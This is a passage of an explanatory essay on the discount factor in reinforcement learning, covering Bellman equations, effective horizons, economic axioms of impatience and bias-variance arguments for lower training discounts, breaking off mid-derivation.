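# The discount factor in reinforcement learning as a designer's choice

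## What the discount factor does

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. Many actions have delayed consequences, so designers have to decide how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. They usually do this with the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 written γ (gamma). Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 after one step of delay, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and at γ = 1 delay makes no difference.

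### States, policies and values

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of landing in each next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that helps to predict the future. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) lists the discount factor γ as a fifth component of the process. This is common practice, but it can make γ look like a property of the environment rather than a choice made by the designer.

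*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) includes an example small enough to solve by hand. Each period, a maintenance manager checks whether a bus engine has low or high mileage, then keeps or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and the engine has a 50% chance of reaching high mileage by the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacement costs 0.5 and guarantees a low-mileage engine next period. The discount factor is 0.9.

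A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Keep at low mileage, replace at high" is one. The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, here with discounting:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Since chance decides when the engine wears out, the manager can only work with the expected return. The value function gives that expectation for each state under a given policy; a second version, usually written Q, gives it for each state and first action. Values have a useful recursive structure, because the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step on. Applied to the best possible policy, this yields the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

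V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state) ]

For the policy of keeping at low mileage and replacing at high, the engine gives two equations in two unknowns:

V(low) = 1 + 0.9 × [½ V(low) + ½ V(high)]

V(high) = −0.5 + 0.9 × V(low)

The solution is 5.34 for low mileage and 4.31 for high. If the manager keeps a high-mileage engine for one more period and acts optimally afterwards, the value is 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31, or about 4.08. This is less than the 4.31 from replacing the engine immediately, so replacement is the right choice.

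The answer depends on γ, however, even when the bus, the costs and the probabilities stay the same. At γ = 0 replacement is a mistake, since it costs 0.5 today while keeping the engine earns 0.2. Solving the same equations for a general γ shows that the best policy is to run the worn engine forever if γ is below about 0.61 and to replace it every time if γ is higher.

Rawat's manager knows all the probabilities. A learning agent usually does not, and has to estimate values from the transitions it experiences. Three more terms describe how it does so and on what kind of task:

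- Bootstrapping means updating a value estimate with another value estimate instead of waiting for the full return. After one step the agent moves its estimate for the old state towards the reward plus γ times its estimate for the new state, even though the second estimate is itself a guess.
- Function approximation means representing values or policies with a limited set of parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, because a table with one entry per state would be too large. The price is that some policies and value functions fall outside what the parameters can represent.
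- Episodic tasks, such as games of chess, end and restart. Continuing tasks, such as looking after the bus engine, go on without a natural end.

### Two mathematical services

A discount factor γ below 1 keeps infinite sums of rewards finite. In a continuing task, the undiscounted total is often infinite, so it cannot rank policies. For example, suppose running a worn engine forever earns 0.2 per period, while replacing it whenever it wears out earns 0.5 per period on average. The second policy is better, but both totals are infinite. With γ below 1, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Chen and colleagues note that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every value under every policy lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Episodic tasks that are sure to end do not need discounting for this purpose, because their sums have finitely many terms.

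The discount factor also helps with computation. An algorithm called value iteration starts with an arbitrary table of guesses for the value of each state, puts it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, takes the result as a new table, and repeats. It works because each update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two tables closer together, multiplying the distance between them by at most γ.

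Take two tables U and V, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. Pick a state s and an action a. The update computes the reward plus γ times an average over next states, once with U and once with V. The reward is the same in both and cancels, which leaves

γ × | average of U(s′) − V(s′) | ≤ γd,

because an average of differences cannot exceed the largest of them. The update then takes the best action in each table. This cannot widen the gap either, since the maxima of two lists never differ by more than the lists do at their most different entry. So after one update the two tables differ by at most γd in every state.

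The update leaves the true optimal value function unchanged and moves any other table towards it. After k updates, the error is at most γᵏ times the original error. Only one function can be left unchanged, because if there were two, an update would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they were. Rawat credits the general form of the result to David Blackwell, who proved it in 1965 for discounted problems with very general sets of states and actions.

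On the bus engine, starting from a guess of zero for both states, the largest error falls slowly but steadily from 5.34 to 4.34, then 3.91, then 3.47. Chen and colleagues use the bound to show that bringing the error below ε takes at most 1/(1−γ) × ln(initial error/ε) updates, however many states there are. For the engine and an error of 0.01, this limit is about 63 updates at γ = 0.9 and about 850 at γ = 0.99. Caring about the more distant future therefore takes more computation, roughly in proportion to 1/(1−γ).

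The argument fails without discounting. Let V be the table U with 1 added to every entry. At γ = 1, the two updated tables still differ by exactly 1, so the update has not shrunk the difference between them. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) makes this point about the Bellman update for average reward, the long-run reward per step, which has no γ in it. In episodic tasks, repeated updates still converge at γ = 1 if every policy eventually ends the episode.

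The proof also assumes a table with an entry for every state and exact averages over next states. Practical agents often learn instead from sampled transitions, which give noisy versions of the update, and use neural networks, which may be unable to represent the updated table. Rawat counts the lack of global convergence guarantees outside the tabular setting among the main weaknesses of reinforcement learning. A γ below 1 may therefore help a large neural network converge, but it does not guarantee convergence as it does under the proof's assumptions.

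### From γ to a number of steps

Researchers often convert γ into the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), because γ itself is hard to interpret. The effective horizon is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count appreciably. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens it tenfold, from 100 steps to 1,000, though the change in γ looks negligible. The effective horizon also caps the values and sets the number of updates described above.

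The half-life, a more literal measure, is the number of steps n after which a reward loses half its weight. Solving γⁿ = ½ gives n = ln 2/(−ln γ). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an ε-effective horizon as the number of steps needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the total weight. The weight left after n steps is γⁿ of the whole, so this horizon is log ε/log γ, rounded up. Setting ε to one half gives the half-life, up to this rounding.

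| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Half-life in steps | Steps holding 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, as the last column shows. At γ = 0.99, about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. A reward at step 300 keeps about 5% of its weight, so a large enough one can still decide what the agent does now.

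In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, the number of steps one has to look ahead to get the return right within a given tolerance depends on both γ and the largest possible reward. If rewards never exceed 1 and an error of 0.01 is acceptable, 66 steps are enough at γ = 0.9, but 917 are needed at γ = 0.99.

All of these figures are measured in steps, and the designer chooses how long a step lasts. With a γ of 0.99, the effective horizon is ten seconds for a robot that chooses an action ten times a second, and more than eight years for a firm that decides once a month. Halving the length of a step without changing γ also halves the horizon in real time.

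### A choice that reverses twice

On many problems, raising γ only ever shifts the choice towards the option that pays off later. In the bus engine problem, the choice switches once, at a γ of 0.61. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives another example, a fork with a reward of 10 on the left and a distant jackpot on the right. The paper's table gives the jackpot's discounted value as 200γ⁴, which passes 10 at a γ of about 0.47 and stays above it as γ rises.

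Their other example, the "deterministic hazard fork", behaves differently. The left branch pays 10 at once. The right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50. Discounting leaves the left branch at 10 and makes the right branch worth

0 + 50γ − 50γ² = 50γ(1 − γ).

| γ | Left | Right | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | Right |
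| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | Left |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Left |

Setting 50γ(1 − γ) equal to 10 gives the exact crossing points, γ = (1 ± √0.2)/2, or about 0.28 and 0.72. The right branch is best only between them. When γ is very low, the delayed 50 is worth less than the immediate 10. In the middle range, the 50 keeps much of its value, while the loss one step later is discounted noticeably more. At γ = 0.5, for example, the gain is worth 25 and the loss −12.5. As γ approaches 1, the discounted loss becomes almost as large as the gain and nearly cancels it.

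The algebra also shows when to expect this. Subtracting the left branch's rewards from the right's, step by step, gives −10, +50 and −50, so the sign changes twice. These differences are the coefficients of a polynomial in γ. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes, so a comparison between two fixed streams of reward can reverse at most that many times as γ rises. A small reward now against a large one later gives one sign change and one switch. Gains with delayed penalties, which are not unusual, can give more.

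This makes it hard to infer an agent's patience from its behaviour. At this fork, the best choice is the same at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and so are the values of the two options, 4.5 and 10. The agent makes that choice at γ = 0.1 because it gives almost no weight to the prize, and at γ = 0.9 because it gives nearly full weight to the loss that follows the prize.

### A preference or a setting

The rewards alone do not determine which γ is correct for the hazard fork. If only the undiscounted total of rewards matters, the left branch is better, 10 to 0, and a designer who picked γ = 0.5 to speed up learning has produced an agent that takes the worse branch. If a reward two steps away really is worth a quarter as much as an immediate one, the same agent has chosen well.

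The symbol γ usually stands for both the training discount, which the learning algorithm uses, and the evaluation discount, often 1, by which people judge the finished policy. In experiments, matching the two does not always give the best results. While developing a method for mixing value estimates from several discount factors, Samiei and colleagues trained agents to gather 40 rewards scattered over a grid and scored them mainly by the total they collected. Of the ten training discounts they tried, the highest of which was 1, the best was 0.938 when the rewards lay close together and 0.969 when they were more spread out. These are small tabular problems, but they show that a training discount below 1 can serve an undiscounted goal better than a training discount of 1.

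Introductory accounts tend to offer both justifications together. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) cites the apparent preference of humans and animals for immediate rewards, and also notes that theory and numerical algorithms are easier to develop when γ is below 1. There is no obvious reason why a claim about what is valuable and a claim about mathematical convenience should lead to the same value of γ. Rawat sees this as a division between two disciplines. Economists treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences and derive it from axioms about choice, while in reinforcement learning it is often a tuning parameter that the user picks.

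The discount factor γ can be read either as a statement of what the designer wants or as a setting of the learning algorithm. If γ belongs to the task, perhaps because money earns interest or because the process may end at any step, then changing it changes the problem, and the designer should not adjust it to speed up convergence. If γ belongs to the algorithm, the designer may choose whatever value produces the best policy by some independent standard, but has to be able to say what that standard is.

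## The discount factor as part of the task

A discount factor that belongs to the task has to come either from the environment or from what the designer wants.

### A chance of ending at every step

Suppose that after every step the process continues with probability γ and ends with probability 1−γ, whatever the agent does, and that no rewards follow the end. Suppose also that the agent maximises the plain, undiscounted total. The first reward is certain to arrive. The second arrives only if the process survives one step, which has probability γ, and the third only if it survives two, which has probability γ². Since survival does not depend on states or actions, the probability of getting that far simply multiplies each expected reward:

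E[total before the end] = E[R₁] + γE[R₂] + γ²E[R₃] + …

The right-hand side is the expected discounted return of the same policy in a process that never ends. Every policy therefore has the same value in both problems, so the same policy is best in both. The process that ends produces 1/(1−γ) rewards on average, so the effective horizon is its average lifetime.

Some tasks do have such a rate. A firm that loses 2% of its subscribers each month, so that the average subscription lasts 50 months, can use a monthly γ of 0.98 when it decides what to offer them. Similar cases include equipment that may break beyond repair and contracts that the other side may cancel.

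But real hazards often depend on what the agent does. Suppose a bus on a careful schedule earns 1 a day and has a 90% chance of surviving each day, while on a reckless schedule it earns 1.2 and has an 80% chance. The expected totals are 1/0.1 = 10 and 1.2/0.2 = 6. A designer who discounts both schedules at 0.9 gets 10 and 12, and trains an agent to drive recklessly. If the simulator already ends the episode when the bus crashes, discounting for the same risk counts it twice. If the designer doesn't know the hazard rate, averaging over the possible rates gives weights that no longer shrink by a constant factor, which is one way to get hyperbolic discounting.

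Many discount factors used in practice also can't be explained as survival rates. If γ were a survival rate, a robot that acts ten times a second with a γ of 0.99 would last ten seconds on average. In Samiei and colleagues' grid experiments, the best training discounts would imply average lifetimes of 16 steps when the rewards were close together and 32 when they were more spread out, but moving rewards apart does not make a process last longer.

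### Discounts that depend on the transition

When hazards vary, a designer can let γ vary too. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) moves γ and the rewards out of the Markov decision process, leaving only states, actions and transition probabilities. A separate task specifies the rewards and a discount γ(s, a, s′) between 0 and 1 for each transition from state s to state s′ under action a. The weight of a reward is the product of the discounts on all the transitions before it. Many tasks can then be defined in the same office, such as reaching the kitchen or the conference room.

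A discount of 0 ends an episode because later rewards no longer count. The agent can then move straight to a new starting state, so the designer does not need to add an artificial final state. White also covers options, which are sub-behaviours that stop in state s′ with probability β(s′). Their discount is the probability of continuing, 1−β(s′), as in the survival argument, but here it depends on the state.

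White's main demonstration is a simulated taxi that loses 1 per step, plus a turning penalty that doubles when a passenger is on board. With a discount of 0 on the pickup, the taxi took the route with the fewest turns to the passenger, ended up facing the wrong way, and scored −8 for the trip. With 0.1 on the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it also planned for the second leg and scored −7.7. When White attached the 0 to being at the pickup point with a passenger, rather than to the pickup itself, the taxi never delivered anyone. Returning to that point cut off all future penalties, so the taxi stayed near it indefinitely.

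White presents the discount as part of the task, but the 0.1 is a way of dividing the problem into subgoals, not a judgment that the journey with the passenger matters a tenth as much as the journey to collect them. Both journeys count equally in the comparison between −8 and −7.7. White recommends such discounts partly because they can improve learning.

### Discounting as a preference

Economists have another reason to put a discount factor in the problem, which is that people may prefer to have good things sooner. The usual starting point is Paul Samuelson's "A Note on Measurement of Utility" (1937). Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson mainly wanted to measure utility, the satisfaction a person gets from income, and needed choices over time as a means to that end. He imagined a person who receives a sum of money and spreads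 it over a period, with interest on whatever remains unspent. The person maximises

J = ∫ U(x) e^(−πt) dt,

where U(x) is the satisfaction from spending at rate x and π is the discount rate. The weight falls by a factor of e^(−π) per unit of time, which corresponds to γ. If each extra unit of spending brings less satisfaction than the one before, a person whose π exceeds the interest rate spends less as time passes. Spending patterns therefore carry information about preferences.

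Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such an integral. One restriction of the integral is that satisfaction at each moment depends only on spending at that moment. But Fievet points out that how much a diner values the first dish may depend on whether there will be a second.

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived impatience from more basic properties of preferences instead of assuming it. His subject was the ranking of infinite streams of consumption. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a cleaner version, which repairs some errors in the original, including an unintended implication that utility must be bounded. Besides technical conditions such as continuity, it has four main requirements:

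- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can make a stream better or worse.
- Independence: trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on what happens afterwards.
- Stationarity: if two streams begin with the same item, dropping it and moving everything else forward by one period does not change which stream is better.
- Tail robustness: changes in a sufficiently remote future do not overturn a strict preference for or against a constant stream.

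HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* illustrates stationarity with apples. Someone who prefers one apple today to two tomorrow must also prefer one apple in 30 days to two in 31.

The constant factor comes from combining independence with stationarity. Together they make it possible to write the value of a stream as a sum v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + …, with a separate function for each period. Now put the same item in front of every stream. Each x₁ moves to period 2, where v₂ evaluates it, each x₂ moves to period 3, and so on. By stationarity the ranking stays the same, so the functions v₂, v₃, … must rank the original streams exactly as v₁, v₂, … do. Two sums of this kind can agree on every comparison only if one is a rescaled version of the other, apart from added constants. A single number ρ therefore links each function to the next, and the value of the stream becomes

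u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …

Here ρ plays the role of γ. Tail robustness implies impatience, meaning ρ below 1, because if ρ were 1 or more, a permanent improvement would outweigh any loss today, however late the improvement began.

The preferences determine exactly one ρ, but the axioms do not fix its value. A person with a factor of 0.5 and a person with 0.99 both satisfy them, so an economist who wants the number has to estimate it from choices. Rawat contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, where researchers try to recover people's objectives from data, with a "control culture" in engineering, where engineers usually take the objective as given and look for a good policy. In the bus engine problem, an economist who sees a firm replace every worn engine can infer that the firm's discount factor is above about 0.61, while an engineer sets γ to 0.9 and computes when to replace the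 engine. Before training, the agent has no preferences for the engineer to estimate, and human data provide no obvious value to use instead. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) reviewed three decades of studies and reported "spectacular variation" in the implied discount rates.

A designer might also reject some of the axioms. Deadlines, for example, violate stationarity. A courier robot with a noon deadline may rightly prefer delivering a large parcel at 11:59 to a small one at 11:30, but if both plans start two minutes later, the large parcel will be late and the small one is the better choice. The designer can easily fix this by including the time of day in the state.

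Sensitivity is harder to repair. HET Website defends it on ethical grounds, since a planner without it could starve the first generation for a tiny permanent gain. But the designer of a factory controller might accept a day of lost output for a permanent gain. The case for average reward begins with tasks like this, where only long-run output per day matters and a single day makes no difference.

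### Seven axioms for an agent

Koopmans's streams involve neither chance nor actions. Economists have since extended the approach to uncertainty. Bastianello and Faro (2019), in *Time discounting under uncertainty*, for example, show that a strong form of stationarity characterises discounted expected utility. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the agent's situation instead. The things to rank are "prospects", each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there, and lotteries over prospects. The seven axioms are:

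1. Asymmetry: if p is better than q, then q is not better than p.
2. Negative transitivity: if p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r.
3. Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: no option is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it settles a comparison.
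5. Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: two policies that produce identical behaviour from a state are equally good there.
6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for what follows an action in the same way just before and just after choosing that action.
7. Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good, as n grows, as following the first policy forever.

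By a classic theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the first four axioms give every prospect a numerical utility U, which is unique except for its zero point and its unit. Now fix a state s and an action a. The agent can rank later plans by their utility before taking the action, or by their expected utility from the next state onward. Dynamic consistency makes the two rankings agree, even for lotteries over plans, so the two scales can differ only in zero point and unit:

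U(s, a, then plan) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(next state, plan)]

This has the form of a Bellman equation, in which the shift in zero point acts as a reward and the change of unit acts as a discount factor. But the argument applies to each state and action separately, so Γ can vary between them.

Pitis gives an example of preferences that a constant discount factor cannot represent. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. Suppose, for illustration, that the best plan is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle path, and that delaying the descent by one step lowers the value by 10 on either. With γ = 0.9, the reward r for a step along the high path must then satisfy r + 0.9 × 70 = 60, so r = −3, and staying there forever is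 worth −30. The same calculation for the middle path gives −2 per step and −20 in total. These values, which are the ones Pitis reports, put the two paths in the wrong order. With these numbers, any constant γ puts the high path 10 below the middle one. Using separate factors, 0.5 with a reward of 25 on the high path and 0.875 with a reward of 0 on the middle path, gives the correct values of 50 and 0.

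The factor may exceed 1 for some actions. Earlier economists had ruled this out by imagining the same step repeated forever, which would make utility grow without limit. Pitis answers that the repetition may be impossible, just as a chess game cannot consist of the same pawn move repeated. If an agent has to alternate between steps with factors of 1.25 and 0.64, each pair of steps multiplies later utility by 0.8, so the distant future still counts for less and less, as horizon continuity requires. The preference argument therefore allows factors above 1, which the survival argument rules out because a probability cannot exceed 1.

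Another of Pitis's theorems weakens the idea that a task has one correct γ. For any constant γ from 0 up to but not including 1, there is a reward function that gives the same optimal policy and the same optimal values:

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γE[U*(s′)],

where U* is the utility of acting optimally afterwards. Even a bus manager with γ = 0 would replace a worn engine if the reward were 4.31 for replacing it and 4.08 for keeping it, the two values from the original problem. For an agent that finds the optimal policy, then, the designer can trade γ against the rewards. The catch is that writing down these rewards requires knowing the optimal values in advance. And an agent that falls short of the optimum may rank the remaining policies wrongly, as happens on the cliff.

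### The discount factor in the reward hypothesis

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask when a goal can be expressed as a reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. The paper describes a goal as a ranking of histories (sequences of observations and actions) and of lotteries over them.

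If the ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a reward always exists in a trivial sense, because the reward at each step can be defined as the change in utility that the step brings. But this reward may depend on the entire history. To get one that depends only on the latest observation and action, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. When the same transition t is added to the front of two histories, A and B, the axiom requires the preference between the longer histories to be γ(t) times as strong as the preference between A and B. Lotteries make strength of preference measurable. For instance, when γ(t) is 1, a coin flip between "t then A" and B must be as good as a coin flip between "t then B" and A, so it does not matter which history the transition delays, even if A is far better than B.

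The theorem is that a ranking satisfies all five axioms if and only if some utility function represents it and has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

with every γ(t) between 0 and 1. On this account the designer does not pick a goal and then a discount factor, because the preferences that make up the goal already fix γ(t). A constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a constant of 1 gives total or average reward, and zeros at certain transitions give episodes.

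The new axiom already contains γ, so using it comes close to assuming the conclusion. But Bowling and colleagues also show that a simpler condition gives most of the result. If putting the same transition in front of two options never changes which is better, the other four axioms guarantee a multiplier of zero or more. The simpler condition does not guarantee the upper limit of 1, which Pitis rejects.

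A designer with safety limits is more likely to object to independence. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected accident cost at or below 1. Plan A earns 5 at a cost of 1, and plan B earns 8 at a cost of 2, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Now suppose the taxi follows the chosen plan with probability one half and otherwise stays parked, which earns and costs nothing. Both mixtures respect the limit, but the one with B earns 4 and the one with A earns 2.5, so the order reverses. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that goals with constraints can violate both independence and continuity. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that accepting the hypothesis means giving up goals whose parts are incomparable or incommensurable; changing γ solves neither this problem nor the one with constraints.

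### Tasks that come without a discount factor

One objection to treating the discount factor as part of the task is that few tasks come with one. Most benchmark scores in games and simulated robotics are undiscounted totals. With γ = 0.99, a point 100 steps away is worth about 37% of a point now, but the rules of a video game include no such reduction.

One reply is that most tasks do not come with a reward function either. Somebody has to decide how bad a collision is compared with a late delivery, and that decision can include how bad a delay is. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to the case where the preferences belong to the designer rather than the agent. The designer can also discount the rewards before passing them to the agent, which then only has to add them up.

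This is a good defence of a designer who values later rewards less and would judge the finished policy accordingly, but it does not help a designer who trains at 0.99 and then ranks policies by total score. In the theorem's terms, the second designer's preferences have γ = 1, so they need to justify the 0.99 by its effect on learning.

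## The discount factor as a way to reduce estimation error

A designer who trains with a discount factor of 0.99 and then ranks policies by total undiscounted score can defend the choice on statistical grounds. The agent has to estimate expected returns from samples, and with the same experience it can usually estimate a short-horizon return more accurately than a long one. If the gain in accuracy outweighs the harm of optimising the wrong quantity, the resulting policy gets a higher total score than one trained without discounting. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which uses a neural network to choose γ for each state, describes this use of γ as a trade between bias and variance.

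Bias here means the systematic error from using the wrong discount, which would remain even with unlimited data. Variance is the scatter in the estimates that comes from having limited data.

### Bias and variance

Write γₑ for the evaluation discount and γ for a smaller training discount, and suppose every reward lies between 0 and Rmax. Fix a policy. A reward t steps away has weight γₑᵗ in one value and γᵗ in the other, so the lower discount removes at most (γₑᵗ − γᵗ)Rmax at that step. Adding up all the steps gives

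value at γₑ − value at γ ≤ Rmax × [1/(1−γₑ) − 1/(1−γ)] = Rmax(γₑ − γ) / ((1−γₑ)(1−γ)).

The same number limits how much worse the chosen policy can be. Let π be the best policy under discount factor γ and π* the best under γₑ. Because rewards are never negative, π is worth at least as much at γₑ as at γ, and at γ it is worth at least as much as π*. So, judged at γₑ, π is worse than π* by at most the difference between π*'s value at γₑ and its value at γ.

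With γₑ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, no value exceeds 100. The bound is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.98. These bounds are large, but they cover the worst case, and decisions depend only on how policies rank. In the bus engine problem, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the value of a low-mileage engine from 5.3 to 50.3, yet both settings are above the switching point of about 0.61, so planning at 0.9 gives the same policy as planning at 0.99. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, use the term "Blackwell discount factor" for the point above which the best policy no longer changes. Every task with finitely many states and actions has one, and a training discount above it adds no bias to the policy.

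Below the threshold, the loss from a short horizon depends on the task. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) looked for task features that limit this loss when the agent's model is accurate. One is how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. If an online shop's recommendation to one visitor has no effect on who visits next, the shop loses nothing by setting γ to 0.

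For the variance, suppose the rewards are independent and each has variance σ². Multiplying a reward by γᵗ multiplies its variance by γ²ᵗ, and the variances of independent terms add up, so the return has variance

σ²(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = σ²/(1−γ²).

If rewards are independent and each has variance σ², the variance of the discounted return over a long episode approaches σ²/(1−γ²). This is about 5σ² at γ = 0.9, 50σ² at 0.99 and 500σ² at 0.999. At γ = 1, the variance grows with every step. Variance is higher when rewards are positively correlated. If one early chance event raises or lowers all later rewards together, it approaches σ²/(1−γ)², which is 100σ² at γ = 0.9 and 10,000σ² at 0.99.

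To combine the two sides in an example, suppose an action raises the expected reward by 0.1 immediately, and the increase shrinks by 20% at each later step, so the total undiscounted effect is 0.5. Let σ be 1. The last column gives the number of sampled returns the agent must average before the effect is twice its standard error, assuming the agent already knows the alternative's value.

| γ | Effect at this γ | Standard deviation of one return | Returns needed |
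|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.3 | 165 |
| 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.1 | 870 |
| 0.999 | 0.50 | 22.4 | 8,070 |

At γ = 0.9 the agent understates the effect by 29%, but it needs about a fiftieth of the data it would need at γ = 0.999. If the benefit arrives 300 steps later, 0.999 is the better choice, because at 0.9 the benefit keeps less than a trillionth of its weight and the agent could not detect it with any realistic amount of data.

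### Approximation errors in Tetris

An early demonstration used Tetris, where a completed line counts the same whenever the player clears it, so the natural discount factor is 1. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, trained players by value iteration, estimating values from a limited set of board features instead of storing a full table. They ran each setting 10 times and scored it on 100 games. The players cleared a little over 20,000 lines per game on average with γ between 0.84 and 0.88, compared with about 4,000 at γ = 1.

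The features also cannot represent the true values, so each update leaves an error, which bootstrapping passes on to other states. A lower γ shrinks this error each time it is passed on. Petrik and Scherrer first tried to explain the result with the standard error bounds. If each update is off by a fraction ε of the largest possible value, the bound on total loss is proportional to 2γε/(1−γ)³, which falls very quickly as γ falls. In their example, with an evaluation discount of 0.9 and ε at 1%, the sum of this bound and the bias bound is smallest at a γ of about 0.8.

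Petrik and Scherrer then showed that the first explanation is inadequate. With bounded rewards, no policy can lose more than a constant times 1/(1−γ), so the standard bounds can overstate the error a thousandfold at γ = 0.999. Their second explanation relies on how rarely Tetris gives a reward. The board is ten squares wide and each piece fills four, so completing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, whereas approximation errors arise after every piece. Discounting therefore removes more error than reward. This is plausible, but their calculation supports it only weakly. With an evaluation discount of 0.99, it predicts a gain from cutting γ by 0.1 only if the approximation error reaches about 40% of the largest conceivable return. It does not account for a fivefold improvement, and they recommend finding a good γ by trial.

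### Overfitting to a poor model

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) studied an agent that estimates the transition probabilities from data and then plans as if the estimates were exact. Their argument is about how many different policies the agent could end up choosing.

Suppose the agent knows the rewards but not the transitions. At γ = 0, ignoring ties, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be optimal. As γ rises, more policies become optimal for some possible set of transitions, and every policy that could be optimal at a lower γ still can be. For example, suppose a policy is optimal at γ = 0.9, and its environment is then slowed down so that at each step the agent stays where it is with probability 10/11 and otherwise moves as before. At γ = 0.99, every policy's value in the slowed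 environment is exactly ten times its value in the original at γ = 0.9, so the ranking is the same and the policy is still optimal. With 10 states and 2 actions, the number of policies that could be optimal grows from 1 at γ = 0 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies when γ is close to 1, provided at least one state does not offer the top reward.

The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that errors in the estimated model make a bad policy look best. This is overfitting, as when a curve with too many parameters follows the noise in a handful of points. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the loss is no larger than the bias bound plus

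2Rmax/(1−γ)² × √( ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n ),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, N is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of observed transitions for each state and action. The bias term falls as γ rises and this one grows, so the sum can have its minimum at an intermediate γ, which moves up as n increases.

The formula is far too cautious to use for choosing γ. With 10 states, 2 actions, an evaluation discount of 0.99 and 95% confidence, it gives a γ of 0.9 or more only when there are over 5,000 samples for each state-action pair. With 25 samples, it gives γ = 0.

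The experiments are more informative. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks of this size, in which each action could lead to five of the ten states, and gave the planner between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten random steps. They evaluated every policy with a discount factor of 0.99. The best training discount, averaged over tasks and datasets, was between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Similarly, when a planner sampled possible futures from an exact simulator, the best search depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000. However, random tasks favour short horizons because their transitions scramble the state within a few steps, so an action has little influence on the distant future. A γ of 0.5 would perform much worse in a maze or a long construction job.

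### A penalty on large values

Many agents learn values directly, without a model. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found that for several bootstrapping methods a lower γ is exactly equivalent to regularisation, meaning an extra term in the learning objective that discourages the algorithm from fitting noise. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the agent adjusts V(s) in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). This error can also take the form

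(γ/γₑ) × [ (γₑ/γ)r + γₑV(s′) − V(s) − ((γₑ−γ)/γ)V(s) ].

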